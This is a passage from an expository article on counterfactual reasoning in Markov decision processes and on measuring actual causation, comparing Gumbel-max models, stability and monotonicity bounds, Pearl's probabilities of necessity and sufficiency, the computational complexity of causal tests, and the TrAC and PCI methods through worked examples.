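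The robot either fails or arrives, so only the difference D between the noise for failing and the noise for arriving matters. The robot fails on the bridge if D is above log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, and on the road if D is above log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Any value of D that would make it fail on the road would therefore also make it fail on the bridge. It fails on the bridge with probability 0.4 and would fail on both routes with probability 0.3. Given that it failed on the bridge, it would therefore have arrived by road with probability 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, the same answer as under the shared draw.

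With more outcomes, researchers usually estimate the answer by sampling the noise that fits the observed step. The simplest method draws all the noise afresh each time and discards any draws that don't reproduce the observation. This is slow for rare events, because a transition with probability 0.0001 takes 10,000 draws on average for each one kept. A faster method works from the top down.

1. Draw the winning score from a standard Gumbel distribution and assign it to the state that actually came next.
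2. Draw a score for every other state that could have come next, restricted to values below the winning score.
3. Subtract each state's log probability from its score, which leaves its noise. States that could not have come next get fresh noise, since the observation carries no information about them.
4. Add the log probabilities under the other action and see which state wins.

Repeating this many times and counting the winners gives the counterfactual probabilities.

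Oberst and Sontag used the model to look for flaws in a learned treatment policy. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, hid glucose levels and diabetes from the learner, and trained a policy on the remaining data. Two standard evaluation methods rated this policy above the one that had treated the patients, although it was actually worse. The counterfactual runs overestimated the policy just as much on average, but each run was for a particular patient. In 10% of the cases, the patient had died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. In one of these, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, because patients whose other three vital signs were normal usually went home once treatment stopped. This flaw lay in the learned probabilities, so another mechanism with the same probabilities might have exposed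 it too.

### Counterfactual stability

Oberst and Sontag justify the Gumbel-max model by a property they call counterfactual stability. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i under the action taken and pᵢ′ its probability under the alternative. A model is stable if, whenever outcome i occurred, the alternative could not have led to outcome j instead unless

pⱼ′/pⱼ > pᵢ′/pᵢ.

An observed outcome i changes to another outcome j only if j becomes more likely relative to i. The Gumbel-max model has this property because its noise is held fixed when the action changes. Changing the action adds log(pᵢ′/pᵢ) to the score of i and log(pⱼ′/pⱼ) to the score of j, where p and p′ are the probabilities before and after the change. Since j originally had the lower score, it can exceed i only if the amount added to its score is larger.

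Stability alone gives 0.25 for the robot. Taking the road instead of the bridge multiplies the probability of arriving by 0.7/0.6 ≈ 1.17 and the probability of failing by 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Under stability, a robot that arrived by bridge would therefore also have arrived by road. Every road failure then happens in a context where the bridge fails too, so both routes fail together with probability 0.3, and the answer is 1 − 0.3/0.4 = 0.25. Oberst and Sontag prove that, with two actions and two outcomes, stability implies an assumption familiar from epidemiology, that a treatment which helps on average harms nobody. This is a strong assumption for deliveries, because a single traffic jam on a day when the bridge was clear would violate it.

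The case for stability is clearest in their example with four next states, where the run reached state 2 and one version of the interval recipe replaced it with state 3. Under the alternative, state 2 keeps its probability of 0.25, state 1 falls from 0.25 to 0, state 3 falls from 0.3 to 0.25, and state 4 rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Stability therefore rules out state 3 and allows only state 4 to replace state 2, because only state 4 became more likely.

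It doesn't settle how often state 4 would have done so. In the Gumbel-max model, the probability that outcome i would have occurred again is

1 / (pᵢ × (1 + Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(pⱼ/pᵢ, pⱼ′/pᵢ′))),

which is 1/(0.25 × 5.2) ≈ 0.77 here. The run would have gone to state 4 with probability 0.23. But if the interval recipe lists the states in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, the run would certainly have gone to state 4, and for these two actions that mechanism satisfies stability as well. Two stable mechanisms with identical transition probabilities thus give 0.23 and 1.

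Oberst and Sontag knew of no other stable mechanism that could reproduce every discrete distribution, and left open whether one exists. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) reports that later work found others. It instead defends the Gumbel-max model using the psychologist Louis Thurstone's theory of choice, in which a chooser gives each option a fixed value plus random noise and takes the highest total. Language models use softmax probabilities, which are proportional to the exponential of each option's value. For the theory to produce probabilities of this form, the noise must be Gumbel. The theory may reasonably describe a program that picks words, but it is harder to see why wind and traffic would act on a robot by adding separate noise to each place it might end up.

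*Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom et al., 2021) replaces stability with a numerical goal, such as minimizing the variance of treatment-effect estimates. It defines a family of mechanisms that includes the Gumbel-max model and trains a member of that family to meet the goal. Low variance helps when estimates must be steady with few samples, but it is not evidence that the chosen mechanism operated in a particular run.

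### Canonical models

Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, showed how to search through all the mechanisms. The noise could take any set of values, but two values that lead to the same next state for every state and action are interchangeable in any counterfactual question. If gusts above 60 kilometres an hour stop the robot on the bridge and gusts above 70 stop it on the road, a model can merge gusts of 62 and 68, since both stop the robot on the bridge but not on the road. After all such mergers, at most one noise value remains for each function from state-action pairs to next states. Zhang and colleagues proved that the resulting canonical models can reproduce every counterfactual distribution that any model with the same causal diagram can produce, provided the observed variables take finitely many values.

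For a Markov decision process, a linear program can then find the limits. Its unknowns are the probabilities of the functions, which must be non-negative, sum to 1 and reproduce every transition probability. The program finds the smallest and largest total probability of the functions that produce both the observed and the imagined transition. Dividing these totals by the probability of the observed transition gives the limits.

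The number of unknowns is the number of states raised to the power of the number of state-action pairs. For a robot that can move in four directions on a four-by-four grid, that is 16⁶⁴, or about 10⁷⁷. The program is even harder to solve when one hidden cause in the diagram affects several variables, because it then contains products of unknowns. Zhang and colleagues therefore also give a method that approximates the limits by random sampling.

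### Limits in closed form

Lally and colleagues proved that one doesn't have to solve the program for Markov decision processes, because the answer depends only on the distributions for the observed and imagined state-action pairs. One can extend any assignment of probabilities that works for these two pairs to a third by dividing each function's probability among the third pair's next states. This doesn't change the probabilities already assigned for the earlier pairs, and one can repeat it until every pair is included.

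Let p be the probability of the observed transition and q that of the imagined one. Without further assumptions, the limits take the same form as for the bridge and the road:

max(0, (q − (1 − p))/p) ≤ counterfactual probability ≤ min(1, q/p).

For the robot, p = 0.4 and q = 0.7 give 0.25 and 1 again.

Such ranges are often wide, and the uncertainty compounds over several steps, so Lally and colleagues add two assumptions. One is counterfactual stability, which they apply only to the observed transition. The other is their own, and they motivate it with a single-action process. From state 0, the process moves to states 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. From state 1, it moves to states 0 and 2 with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. Someone sees it move from 0 to 1 and asks where it would have gone had it been in state 1. States 0 and 2 were equally likely in the observed step and neither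 occurred, so the observation seems to favour neither, and one would expect the probabilities to stay at 0.4 and 0.6. The Gumbel-max model gives 0.35 and 0.65. State 0 is less likely than state 2, so it is chosen only when its noise is unusually high. Neither state was chosen in the observed step, which makes very high noise less likely for both, and this lowers the probability of state 0 relative to state 2.

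Counterfactual monotonicity forbids such shifts. It has two parts:

- The outcome that occurred is at least as probable in the counterfactual as its ordinary transition probability.
- An outcome that could have occurred but did not is at most as probable as its ordinary transition probability.

In the example, monotonicity restricts the answer to between 0.4 and 0.6, whereas Lally and colleagues show that stability alone allows anything from 0 to 1. Monotonicity therefore also excludes the Gumbel-max model, which gives 0.65.

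For the robot, applying stability to the observed failure excludes nothing, since arriving became relatively more likely. Monotonicity requires that the robot would have failed on the road with probability at least 0.3, so its chance of arriving is at most 0.7, which is also the answer under independent draws. This narrows the range from 0.25–1 to 0.25–0.7. In effect, monotonicity assumes that failure on one route never raises the chance of arriving by the other. That is reasonable if wind causes the failures, but false if the cause is a parade that blocks at most one of the two routes. Even with this assumption, the range includes values above and below 0.5, so a court could not tell whether the bridge more likely than not made the difference.

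The general limits under both assumptions are simple enough to compute by hand. Let o be the observed next state, and let pⱼ and qⱼ be the probabilities of state j under the observed and imagined state-action pairs, respectively. If the two pairs share at least one possible next state, the limits are as follows.

| Imagined next state j | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| The observed state o | min(1, qₒ/pₒ) | the larger of qₒ and 1 minus the other states' highest values |
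| Possible in the observed step, excluded by stability | 0 | 0 |
| Possible in the observed step, not excluded | qⱼ | 1 minus the other states' highest values, or 0 if that is negative |
| Impossible in the observed step | min(1 − qₒ, qⱼ/pₒ) | 1 minus the other states' highest values, or 0 if that is negative |

Lally and colleagues illustrate this with a process in which visits to states s₀, s₁ and s₂ earn rewards of 0, 2 and 1. From s₀, action a₀ leads to s₀, s₁ and s₂ with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and action a₁ with probabilities 0.08, 0.1 and 0.82. In a new run, a₀ is better, with an expected reward of 1.4 at the next step compared with 1.02 for a₁. Now suppose the agent took a₀ and stayed in s₀. The counterfactual question is which state it would have reached if it had taken a₁ instead.

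Switching to a₁ multiplies the probability of s₀ by 0.8, that of s₁ by 0.2 and that of s₂ by 2.05, so stability excludes s₁. The counterfactual probability of s₀ is at most 0.08/0.1 = 0.8, and that of s₂ is at most 0.82. Since the two must sum to 1, they are at least 0.18 and 0.2 respectively. So a₁ would have reached s₂ with a probability between 0.2 and 0.82, while repeating a₀ with the same noise would certainly have left the agent in s₀. In this run a₁ would have been the better choice, although a₀ is still the right action to recommend for the next run. The conclusion about this run holds even without the assumptions, because the chance of staying in s₀ under a₁ is still at most 0.8 and both other states give some reward.

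Lally and colleagues measured how wide the ranges are in four simulated environments, one of them in two versions.

| Environment | No assumptions | Stability only | Both assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, p = 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.082 |
| GridWorld, p = 0.4 (more random) | 0.646 | 0.638 | 0.552 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.359 | 0.353 | 0.307 |
| Aircraft | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.180 |
| Sepsis | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.138 |

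The randomness of the environment matters far more than the assumptions do. But the averages exclude transitions with an upper limit of 0, so they do not count cases where stability rules out a possibility.

The formulas are also fast, since they replace sampling with arithmetic. Computing all the ranges for a run was 4 to 251 times faster than computing the Gumbel-max estimates. One can use the ranges to find the policy with the best worst-case reward over every counterfactual process they allow. In the more random GridWorld, this policy had an average worst-case value of −81, compared with −230 for the policy based on the Gumbel-max model. The first policy was guaranteed to rank higher because it maximises worst-case value, so only the size of the gap is informative. Results on average reward were mixed, and the Gumbel-max policy did better for one sepsis run that ended in catastrophe.

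### When the probabilities are estimates

So far the transition probabilities have been exact. In a later extension, Lally and colleagues start from recorded runs. They count the transitions and compute a confidence interval for each probability using Clopper-Pearson, a standard method for proportions. The resulting interval model represents every decision process whose probabilities lie within the intervals. To keep the overall chance of error at 10%, they divide it evenly among the uncertain transitions. They assume that the engineers already know which transitions are possible. They give each of these a small minimum probability because the formulas divide by the probability of the observed transition.

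The limits then have to hold for every process in the interval model and every causal mechanism that fits it. Suppose the engineers know only that the probability of failure is between 0.38 and 0.42 for the bridge and between 0.28 and 0.32 for the road. Estimating the probabilities this precisely takes somewhat over two thousand runs on each route. The highest chance that the failed robot would have arrived by road is 0.72, when the road fails as rarely as the interval allows. The lowest is 1 − 0.32/0.38 ≈ 0.16, when the two failure probabilities are as close as the intervals allow. The range has widened from 0.25–0.7 to 0.16–0.72.

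If the interval model contains the true process with probability at least 90%, then the counterfactual ranges contain the true counterfactual probabilities with probability at least 90% too, because computing the ranges adds no further chance of error. This guarantee covers only sampling error. If the true mechanism violates stability or monotonicity, collecting more data will not make the ranges valid.

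All the upper limits are tight, meaning that some admissible process and mechanism attain them. The lower limits are tight too, except possibly when the observed and imagined steps share possible next states and stability does not force the limit to 0. In that case, the formula subtracts the highest values of all the other states. If no single process attains all of these at once, the true lower limit may be higher. An additional optimisation finds the true limit, but in the experiments it changed the ranges for at most 4.4% of the transitions and narrowed those ranges by at most 0.06 on average. Lally and colleagues recommend the simpler formula.

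A check of the method in the less random GridWorld estimated how well the best policy would have done in 100 runs recorded under a poor one. The average of the counterfactual values over recorded runs must equal the best policy's ordinary expected reward, which is 333.

| Source of the probabilities | Average lower limit | Average upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 249 | 387 |
| 1,000,000 runs | 241 | 389 |
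| 100,000 runs | 228 | 392 |
| 10,000 runs | 183 | 398 |

Every range contains 333. With 10,000 runs the range is 215 wide, and it would still be 138 wide if the probabilities were known exactly. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from not knowing the causal mechanism, even in this modest sample. The check cannot confirm the two assumptions, because every mechanism that fits the probabilities gives 333 on average, whatever it implies about single runs.

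### When the observed run stops mattering

A counterfactual run may move further from the recorded one at every step. In *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) point out that the recorded run can then stop affecting the answer. They prove that if the recorded step and the imagined step have no possible next state in common, the Gumbel-max model gives the imagined step its ordinary transition probabilities. This happens because the model assigns each possible next state its own noise variable. The recorded step gives information only about the noise for the states that could have followed it, and none of those can follow the imagined step. The resulting probability is therefore interventional, since it doesn't depend on what happened in the recorded run.

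How soon this happens depends on how finely the model describes its states. So far, the bridge example has had two outcomes, failing and arriving. A model could also record where the robot got stuck, or by which route it arrived, without changing any of the probabilities.

| Outcomes the model distinguishes | Gumbel-max answer | Range under both assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Failed, arrived | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.7 |
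| Stuck on the bridge, stuck on the road, arrived | 0.56 | 0.25 to 0.7 |
| As above, with arrivals separated by route | 0.7 | 0.25 to 1 |

In the last row the two routes share no outcome, and the answer is the road's success rate. The robot and the weather are the same in every row, yet the Gumbel-max answer rises from well below a half to well above it. This is a serious weakness in a method for explaining particular failures, because the engineer who chose the state description was probably not thinking about counterfactuals.

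The last row also shows that the loss of influence comes from the mechanism, not the world. If a gust of wind stopped the robot on the bridge, the gust is evidence about the road however the model labels its states. The range of 0.25 to 1 reflects that the failure may be highly informative about the road, but the transition probabilities do not determine in which direction. Both assumptions compare outcomes that the two steps share, and here the steps share none, so the assumptions do not narrow the range.

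Kazemi and colleagues respond by restricting which alternatives a counterfactual analysis may consider. A recorded run has one-step influence on an imagined state and action if the recorded step and the imagined one could lead to the same next state. This condition can rule out nearly every departure from the record, so they also define k-step influence, which requires a shared next state only somewhere on a path of k steps. Their algorithm finds the states that the recorded steps could have reached, searches backwards up to k steps from them, and removes every action that might lead outside the resulting set. It then looks for the best policy using the remaining actions. The criterion is lenient because a single shared state is enough, however improbable.

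A tight restriction can rule out every useful alternative. In a four-by-four grid, an agent fell into a dangerous state at the third step of an eleven-step run. With k up to 6, every permitted alternative led back to the same state, and the agent could reach the goal only when k was at least 7. Preventing the deaths of simulated sepsis patients also required a loose restriction, because it meant changing the first few treatments, after which the counterfactual run had little in common with the recorded one. For a patient who was neither dead nor discharged at the end, k = 3 was enough for the best result.

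The definition also exempts the last k steps of a run, which always count as influenced. One experiment models an epidemic that begins with one infected person, nine susceptible people and 20 doses of vaccine, and in the recorded run nobody receives a dose. The number of remaining doses is part of the state, so an imagined run that includes a vaccination can never again share a next state with the record. Kazemi and colleagues report fewer infections as k grows, but every improvement requires a vaccination, so the improvements come entirely from exempting more steps at the end of the run from the restriction.

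## The probability that an event was an actual cause, and the cost of computing it

Even an investigator who has settled on a mechanism rarely knows the context, and an event may be an actual cause in some of the contexts that fit the record but not in others. Pearl deals with this in the book *Causality* (2009) by adding up probabilities. Let e be the evidence, U_e the set of contexts that agree with it, and U_xy the set of contexts in which X = x is an actual cause of Y = y. The probability of actual causation is

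P(X = x caused Y = y | e) = P(U_xy ∩ U_e) / P(U_e).

Within each context, the event either is an actual cause or isn't. The formula gives the total posterior probability of the contexts in which it is. Pearl intended the formula for an earlier test of actual causation, but it works equally well with Halpern's modified definition.

In the earlier run "steady, fast, slipping, brace, fallen", the robot would still have fallen after a slow first step with probability 1/3 under the threshold model, so the probability that the fast step was an actual cause is 2/3. The probability that bracing was an actual cause is 0, because in this model any noise that topples a bracing robot also topples one that strides on. If each action has its own independent draw instead, the probabilities are 0.9 for the fast step and 0.4 for bracing. The choice of mechanism therefore matters as much here as it did for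 counterfactual probabilities.

### Necessity, sufficiency and blame

Pearl had already defined three simpler quantities that use the but-for test without any contingency. Y_x denotes the value Y would have if an intervention set X to x, and x′ denotes the alternative to x.

- The **probability of necessity** is P(Y_x′ ≠ y | X = x, Y = y). Given that the cause and the outcome both occurred, it is the chance that the outcome would have been absent without the cause.
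- The **probability of sufficiency** is P(Y_x = y | X = x′, Y ≠ y). Given that neither occurred, it is the chance that the cause would have produced the outcome.
- The **probability of necessity and sufficiency** is P(Y_x = y and Y_x′ ≠ y), the chance that the outcome occurs with the cause and not without it. It does not depend on what happened in any particular run.

For the robot that took the bridge and failed, the probability of necessity is the chance that it would have arrived by road.

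| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared draw | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Independent draws | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| Opposed draws | 1 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

When a model contains only a route and an outcome, there are no other variables to hold fixed, so the probability of necessity equals the probability of actual causation. The two differ once a model has intermediate variables. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* illustrates this with a bank that checks the credit of 90% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, and rejects everyone it doesn't check. Men who pass the check always get the loan, and men who fail get it 5% of the time. Women who pass get it 90% of the time, and women who fail never get it. Alice has bad credit, applies and is rejected.

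If Alice had been a man, the bank would have granted the loan with probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. If she had had good credit, the probability would have been 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The probability of necessity is therefore higher for her credit than for her gender, although the bank most likely never looked at her credit.

The probability of actual causation reverses the order, putting gender above credit. Suppose U is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the bank checks applicants of either gender if U is below 0.2, only men if U is between 0.2 and 0.9, and nobody if U is above 0.9. In the middle range, Alice did not fail a check. If we hold that fact fixed and make her a man, the bank lends, so gender was a cause throughout this range, which has probability 0.7. Cases where she failed a check but the bank would have lent to a man who failed it add 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, for a total of 0.71. Credit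 was a cause only if the bank checked her and would have lent to her with good credit, which has probability 0.18. If the file shows that no check took place, the probabilities become 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 for gender and 0 for credit.

The contingency involves a man with bad credit who passes a credit check, which is as contrived as Billy's accurate rock missing the bottle. The probability of necessity is the right measure for judging whether Alice would have got the loan as a man, and she almost certainly would not have. Identifying which of her attributes led to the rejection requires the contingency.

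Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, from *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), is also an average over contexts, but each context contributes a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. The probabilities are the agent's own, usually before acting, rather than those of an investigator who has seen the evidence. Halpern recommends using degree of blame for the polluted river, where the smaller polluter, company B, is not a cause under the modified definition. Suppose B thought there was a 30% chance that company A would dump only 50 kilograms, too little to kill the fish without B's addition. B would be fully responsible in that case and not responsible otherwise, so its degree of blame is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3.

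### The desert traveller

Pearl's own illustration is a traveller with two enemies. One puts cyanide in the traveller's canteen. The other, unaware of this, shoots a hole in it, and the water runs out. The traveller dies. Let P be 1 if the poisoner acts and X be 1 if the shooter acts. The noise u is 0 if the traveller drinks before the canteen is empty, and 1 if it is empty first. The variable c records death by cyanide and d death by thirst:

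c = P ∧ (u = 0 ∨ X = 0), d = X ∧ (u = 1 ∨ P = 0), death = c ∨ d.

If the traveller drank first, the possibilities are as follows.

| Situation, with u = 0 | c | d | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No poison | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No poison, d held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No shot | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The poisoning is an actual cause because, with d held at its actual value, removing the poison saves the traveller. The shot is not a cause, since the cyanide kills whether or not anyone shoots. With u = 1 the roles are reversed. If a toxicologist finds cyanide in the body, u must have been 0, so the probability of actual causation is 1 for the poisoner and 0 for the shooter. If there is no cyanide, these probabilities are swapped. Before the toxicology report, an investigator who considers both orders equally likely assigns each enemy a probability of 1/2. The probability of necessity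 cannot identify the cause, because once the investigator knows that both enemies acted, it is 0 for each of them. Without either one, the other would still have killed the traveller.

Now suppose the dose kills only one drinker in ten. If the toxicologist establishes that cyanide killed the traveller, the probability that the poisoner caused the death is still 1, as it would be for a dose that killed one drinker in a million. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* treats this as a shortcoming, arguing that a cause that works through an unreliable path should carry less responsibility.

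The weak dose does affect the probability that the poisoner was the cause while the cause of death is still unknown. If both orders are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the traveller drinks first and dies is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the probability that he finds the canteen empty and dies is 0.5. Given the death, the poisoner was the cause with probability 0.05/0.55 = 1/11. The strength of the dose stops mattering only once the toxicologist has established the cause of death. That seems right for a measure of what caused this death. The degree of blame is better suited to judging how much to blame someone who used a poison that probably wouldn't work.

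### How many contingencies there are

The traveller's case had only four contingencies, so the investigator could work through it by hand. A model with n variables that can be frozen has 2ⁿ contingencies, or about a million for n = 20. Finding every cause, including sets of several events, also requires choosing which variables belong to the candidate cause. Each variable can then be in the candidate cause, frozen, or left to its equation, which gives 3ⁿ combinations, or about 3.5 billion for n = 20. Computing Pearl's probability requires repeating the search in every context consistent with the evidence.

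Halpern proves that a fast general test for actual causes is unlikely to exist. He takes any formula φ of propositional logic with variables X₁ to Xₙ and builds a model in which they all copy a variable X₀, whose actual value is 0. The model also has a variable Y = X₀ ∧ φ, which is therefore 0. Setting X₀ to 1 switches X₁ to Xₙ to 1, except those held at 0. Each contingency is a choice of which variables to hold at 0, and so of which are true. X₀ = 0 is therefore a cause of Y = 0 exactly when some choice makes φ true. A fast test for actual causes would thus also be a fast test for satisfiability, a standard hard problem in computer science.

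Computer scientists describe such difficulty with complexity classes, and a problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in it.

| Definition | Class | What a check involves |
|---|---|---|
| Modified, single event | NP | Find a contingency that reveals the dependence |
| Modified, set of events | D₁ᵖ | Find a contingency, and show that no smaller set would do |
| Original | Σ₂ᵖ | Find a contingency, and show that the outcome survives every way of restoring the remaining variables |
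| Updated | D₂ᵖ | Do the same with the stricter survival condition, and show that no smaller set would do |

A problem is in NP if every correct "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is a contingency and an alternative value for the candidate cause. A problem is in co-NP if every correct "no" has such a proof. Checking that no smaller set would do is a co-NP problem, because one smaller set that works proves the answer is "no". A D₁ᵖ problem combines an NP question with a co-NP question.

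Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Even if someone supplies the right contingency, confirming it is a co-NP problem, because the original definition's second condition must hold for every subset of the remaining variables. A D₂ᵖ problem combines a Σ₂ᵖ question with one from the complementary class, Π₂ᵖ. Halpern takes the result for the original definition from Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2002) and the one for the updated definition from Aleksandrowicz and colleagues (2014). These are worst-case results, and particular models can be much easier.

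### Working backward from the outcome

In November 2026, Woydt and colleagues published TrAC (Tracing Actual Causes), the first algorithm proven to list every actual cause under the modified definition and nothing else. A complete list matters for dividing responsibility because a program that returns only one smallest cause may identify one agent and miss another.

A straightforward search changes a candidate cause, runs the model forward and checks the outcome. TrAC starts from the outcome's absence and works backward through the equations, collecting every combination of values compatible with that absence. For example, the bottle stays whole only if neither rock hits. Suppose the algorithm intervenes on Suzy's throw and Billy's hit. It searches the collection for a combination with the actual noise and with Billy's hit at its actual value of 0. It finds one in which Suzy does not throw,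 so her throw passes AC2. This single lookup replaces a search over alternative values, and it saves the most computation when variables have many possible values.

TrAC generates the sets of variables to test by starting with the outcome and repeatedly replacing variables with their direct causes, keeping them or dropping them. It then splits each resulting set into a candidate cause and a contingency in every possible way. Finally, it discards any candidate that contains a smaller successful one.

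Woydt and colleagues tested TrAC on 390 random models with 3 to 15 yes-or-no variables. Skipping sets that could not yield a new cause removed over 97% of the candidates in the larger, denser models, and TrAC was typically more than ten times faster than brute force. It still needs up to 3ᵃ lookups, where a is the number of variables that can influence the outcome. Memory was an even tighter limit. Each additional variable doubles the number of combinations to store, and a machine with 32 gigabytes could hold every model with 15 variables but not those with 16.

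Earlier methods were faster per query because they computed less. Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020) translate a model with yes-or-no variables into a problem for a logic solver, which returns one smallest cause. Reyd and colleagues (2025) simulate the model forward with sampled alternative values. Their method handles variables with many values and models whose equations cannot be inspected, but it may miss causes.

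### What this means for long runs

A run of T steps contains T + 1 states and T actions, so 15 binary variables can represent seven steps only if each state and action has two possible values. On a four-by-four grid with four moves, a two-step run has 16³ × 4² = 65,536 combinations of states and actions, twice as many as 15 binary variables have, even without counting the noise.

Runs have a structure that general algorithms don't exploit. Suppose that one variable holds the entire state, the final state determines the outcome, and the investigator knows the context. Freezing any state after the candidate action would put the run back on its actual course, so only later actions are worth freezing. For the first action of a 100-step run, that still leaves 2⁹⁹ contingencies. Instead of trying each one, the investigator can change the action and then list the states the run might be in at each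 step, moving each state forward twice, once with the recorded action and once with the action the policy would pick there. Contingencies that lead to the same state at the same step can share one entry, so the list never exceeds the number of states, and the work grows only in proportion to the length of the run. If any state on the final list doesn't produce the outcome, the original action was a cause.

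This makes it practical to check single actions when the state space is small. It helps much less when the state consists of many variables, such as position, speed and battery charge, because the investigator can freeze each one separately and the number of combined states grows exponentially. It also assumes that the context is known, so to get Pearl's probability the investigator must sample contexts that agree with the record and repeat the check in each.

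### Averaging over contingencies

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, published in September 2026, replaces the search with an average. Halpern's definition requires only one contingency that reveals the dependence, whereas Probabilistic Causal Impact (PCI) measures the weighted share of contingencies that reveal it. The analyst chooses the candidate events, the variables the method may freeze, the weight of each combination, and the alternative values to try. For a yes-or-no outcome, the calculation for one candidate goes as follows.

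1. Draw a value for the noise.
2. Draw a set C of events that includes the candidate, and a contingency T that doesn't overlap with it.
3. Run the model with C and T at their actual values, and note whether the outcome still occurs. This is the sufficiency part.
4. Run the model again with the same noise and the same T, but with alternative values for C, and note whether the outcome disappears. This is the necessity part.
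5. Score 1 if the outcome occurred in step 3 and disappeared in step 4, and 0 otherwise. Average over many draws, and multiply by the probability that a randomly drawn set includes the candidate.

With one yes-or-no candidate and nothing to freeze, the PCI score equals Pearl's probability of necessity and sufficiency. For Alice, PCI gives 0.210 for gender and 0.240 for credit if it freezes nothing. If it may also freeze the variable "the check failed", the scores are 0.263 and 0.199, which correctly ranks gender above credit. The margin is much narrower than in Pearl's measure, which gives 0.71 and 0.18 in the same model. The highest possible PCI score here is 2/3, because a third of the sets of candidates leave out the one in question.

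Some contingencies are flukes, which is a reason to weight them differently. Suppose someone drops a lit match beside a petrol pump and the station burns. In another version, the match falls 200 feet away and sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the station. The match is a cause in both versions, but most people would hold the person less responsible in the second. An analyst can reflect this by giving little weight to unlikely contingencies such as the squirrel's run to the station.

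### When a positive score matches Halpern's verdict

The paper also proves a link to Halpern's definition. For a fixed context u, it defines a kernel for each pair of C and T:

Φᵤ(C, T) = weight of (C, T) × [the outcome persists with C and T at their actual values] × [the probability that an alternative value of C removes the outcome with T frozen].

The sum of Φᵤ(C, T) over all contingencies T is positive exactly when C satisfies AC1 and AC2, provided that

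- every pair of non-overlapping C and T has positive weight;
- every alternative combination of values has positive probability;
- no candidate is a deterministic function of the other candidates;
- the method may freeze any variable that the contingency requires.

Continuous variables require two further conditions, roughly that small changes in the cause have small effects and that the altered outcome doesn't fall exactly on the threshold. To satisfy AC3 as well, the analyst keeps only the sets with a positive sum that contain no smaller such set. The remaining sets are exactly the actual causes among the candidates, but finding them requires checking the sets one by one again. The sufficiency factor has little effect on this result, since restoring actual values in a known context changes nothing.

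PCI averages over contexts, and the link no longer holds after averaging, as the traveller's case shows. For this comparison, the paper fixes the order of events to match the forensic finding and leaves the other enemy's action to a coin toss. It chooses the size of the contingency uniformly, then chooses a contingency of that size. The published scores are in the fourth column.

| Case | Enemy | Pearl | PCI, published | PCI, one shared coin toss |
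|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong poison, cyanide found | Poisoner | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| | Shooter | 0 | 5/24 | 1/6 |
| Strong poison, no cyanide | Shooter | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| | Poisoner | 0 | 5/24 | 1/6 |
| Weak poison, cyanide killed | Poisoner | 1 | 5/24 | 5/24 |
| | Shooter | 0 | 7/48 | 1/8 |
| Weak poison, thirst killed | Shooter | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| | Poisoner | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |

PCI ranks the enemies in the same order as Pearl's measure in every case, but the inactive enemy always gets a positive published score. The paper presents this as an advantage, since a would-be murderer should not come out blameless. But in the cyanide case, the shooter's score is positive only because PCI includes worlds where the poisoner never acted, and in those worlds the shot kills. The poisoner is known to have acted, and if the calculation holds that fact fixed, the shooter's score is 0.

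The published scores for the inactive enemy are also inconsistent with the paper's description, in which the two runs of the model share the other enemy's action. The last column gives the scores calculated from the equations with one shared coin toss. The published scores result only if each run has its own toss. The difference matters most for the poisoner in the last case, whose score falls from 1/8 to 0 with a shared toss.

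PCI is also no better than Pearl's measure at reflecting how unreliable a poison is. The poisoner's score falls from 1/3 to 5/24 with the weak dose, but the calculation fixes the dose as fatal, so its one-in-ten chance of killing doesn't affect the score. A dose that kills nine drinkers in ten would also get 5/24. The score falls because the weak-poison model contains an extra variable, "the cyanide was fatal", which the method may freeze, and this reduces the weight of the one contingency that always reveals the poisoner's role. The paper acknowledges that the drop comes from this reweighting. An analyst could produce the same drop by adding such a variable to the strong-poison model.

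The choice of weights can change the scores even more. In the strong-poison case with cyanide found and one shared coin toss, both enemies score 1/2 if all the weight is on freezing nothing. If it is all on freezing d, the poisoner scores 1 and the shooter 0. If it is all on freezing c, both score 0. The paper recommends stating the weights and checking whether rankings change when the candidate sets get larger. This is sensible, but a court would still need a reason to prefer one set of weights.

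### How far PCI scales

In return, PCI is faster to compute. In a benchmark using larger versions of the rock-throwing story, with a limit of 60 minutes per size, exact enumeration timed out at about 17 variables. A version of PCI that uses only the necessity part stayed within the limit up to somewhere between 73 and 145 variables. It made the correct attribution at least 85% of the time up to 89 variables according to one passage of the paper, and up to about 60 according to another.

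PCI can also score causes in processes that unfold over time. In a simulated epidemic with a lockdown and a mask policy, the but-for test could not show which policy was more responsible for infections peaking above a threshold. PCI gave the lockdown about twice the score of the masks and ranked it higher in 18 of 20 simulated epidemics, though there is no exact verdict to compare these results with.

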